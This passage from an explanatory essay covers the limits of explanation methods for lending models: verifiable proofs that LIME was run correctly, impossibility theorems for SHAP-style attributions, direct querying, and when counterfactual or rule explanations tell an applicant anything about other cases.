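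In tests on three lending and income datasets, the proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and took up 13 kilobytes. A variant that first looks for a similar application with the opposite result, then explains that one, took nearly five minutes. The models were small (neural networks with two layers of 16 units, and forests of five or six trees) and the server had 64 processors, so a bank with a much larger model might need a lot of computing power to use the method.

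The proof shows only that the bank ran LIME correctly. In the earlier credit-limit example, LIME could give renting as the reason when only customer status mattered, and the bank could attach a valid proof to that false reason. Fixing the settings in advance stops the bank from choosing them separately for each applicant, but the bank could still commit to settings that favour it. Yadav and colleagues also warn that a developer can train a model to make biased decisions while producing harmless-looking explanations. Preventing that would require a separate proof of how the developer trained the model.

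### The limits of attributions

Some failures would remain even if the bank were honest and the software perfect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods, including SHAP, that have two properties. The features' shares add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output, and if a model only adds up separate effects, each feature's share depends only on its own effect.

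Suppose a model uses only income and gives an applicant a 40% chance of approval, when the average across applicants is 60%. Income's share must be −20 points, because the shares have to add up to the difference. A small raise might increase her chance to 42% under one such model and reduce it to 38% under another. Income has the same share in both models, so she can't tell from that share whether to seek a raise.

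Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem is general. For any share and any behavior of the model near the applicant, some model has both. Anyone who uses the share to choose between two possible behaviors therefore faces the limit

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of detecting a behavior when it is present, and specificity is the guaranteed rate of ruling it out when it is absent. A coin toss achieves 50% on each.

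The theorem assumes that the feature varies over a range, that the comparison group includes people outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the model comes from a family, such as neural networks, that can vary freely outside that neighbourhood. It concerns only guarantees that hold for every model in the family. SHAP can still do better than chance on a particular model, and it gives the right answer when the model is linear.

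Results for typical models are also discouraging, though less absolute. For a family of simple curves, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the share is wrong for between a quarter and half of the models. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approvals. In almost all the tests, SHAP was about as accurate as guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. LIME and simpler local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not reliably.

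Their alternative is to query the model directly. If its output cannot change faster than a known rate $L$, then $n$ randomly chosen changes to one feature will detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$ with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and will never report an effect that isn't there. With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five queries give a 92% chance. The cost rises steeply when features have to change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%. A bank can easily run that many, but an applicant can't.

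Explanations of simple models can also be wrong if features are correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that giving each feature a separate share cannot capture some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes giving shares to groups of features instead. A letter could then treat district and ethnic group together, but someone would still have to find out which of them the model used.

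### What one explanation reveals about other cases

An applicant usually wants to use an explanation to predict what the model would do next time. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask when this is justified. Let $\mathcal F$ be all the models the bank might be using, as far as the applicant knows. After she learns the decision $f(x_0)$ and then the explanation $E(f,x_0)$, the remaining possibilities are

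$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},$$

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}: E(g,x_0)=E(f,x_0)\}.$$

An explanation is informative if it has some chance of ruling out a pattern of decisions on a random sample of other applicants. If it rules out no patterns, the applicant who receives it has learned nothing certain about how the model treats anyone else.

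| Explanation | Applicant knows only that the model is a decision tree | Applicant also knows a limit on the tree's depth |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Not informative | Informative |
| A counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Not informative | Informative |
| The nearest counterfactual | Informative | Informative |
| A rule with exceptions (Anchors) | Not informative | Informative |
| A rule without exceptions (Anchors) | Informative | Informative |

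A deep decision tree can make an exception for a tiny region around any applicant. If the bank truthfully tells an applicant that £45,000 would have got her the loan, the model might still refuse her at £46,000, much as the credit model above approved an applicant at 66% of her limit but not at 55%. No finite number of such explanations removes the problem. The nearest counterfactual does better because no smaller change would have worked, but the search programs that banks can use do not normally guarantee finding it.

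These results cover tables of data, not text, and they assume exact calculations and features that vary continuously. They also concern certainty, and an explanation that falls short of it may still be a good guide if most real models behave smoothly. A counterfactual remains true for the exact application it describes. If every feature is a yes-or-no answer, many real people may share that application, so the argument against counterfactuals does not apply.

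Günther and colleagues suggest adding information about how simple or stable the model is. A bank could do this without publishing the model. It could test a range of applications and tell the woman more than that £45,000 would have been enough. It could say that any income from £45,000 to £60,000 would have secured the loan, provided her debts had not grown and nothing else had got worse. She could use this to plan, and an examiner with access to the model could look for exceptions.
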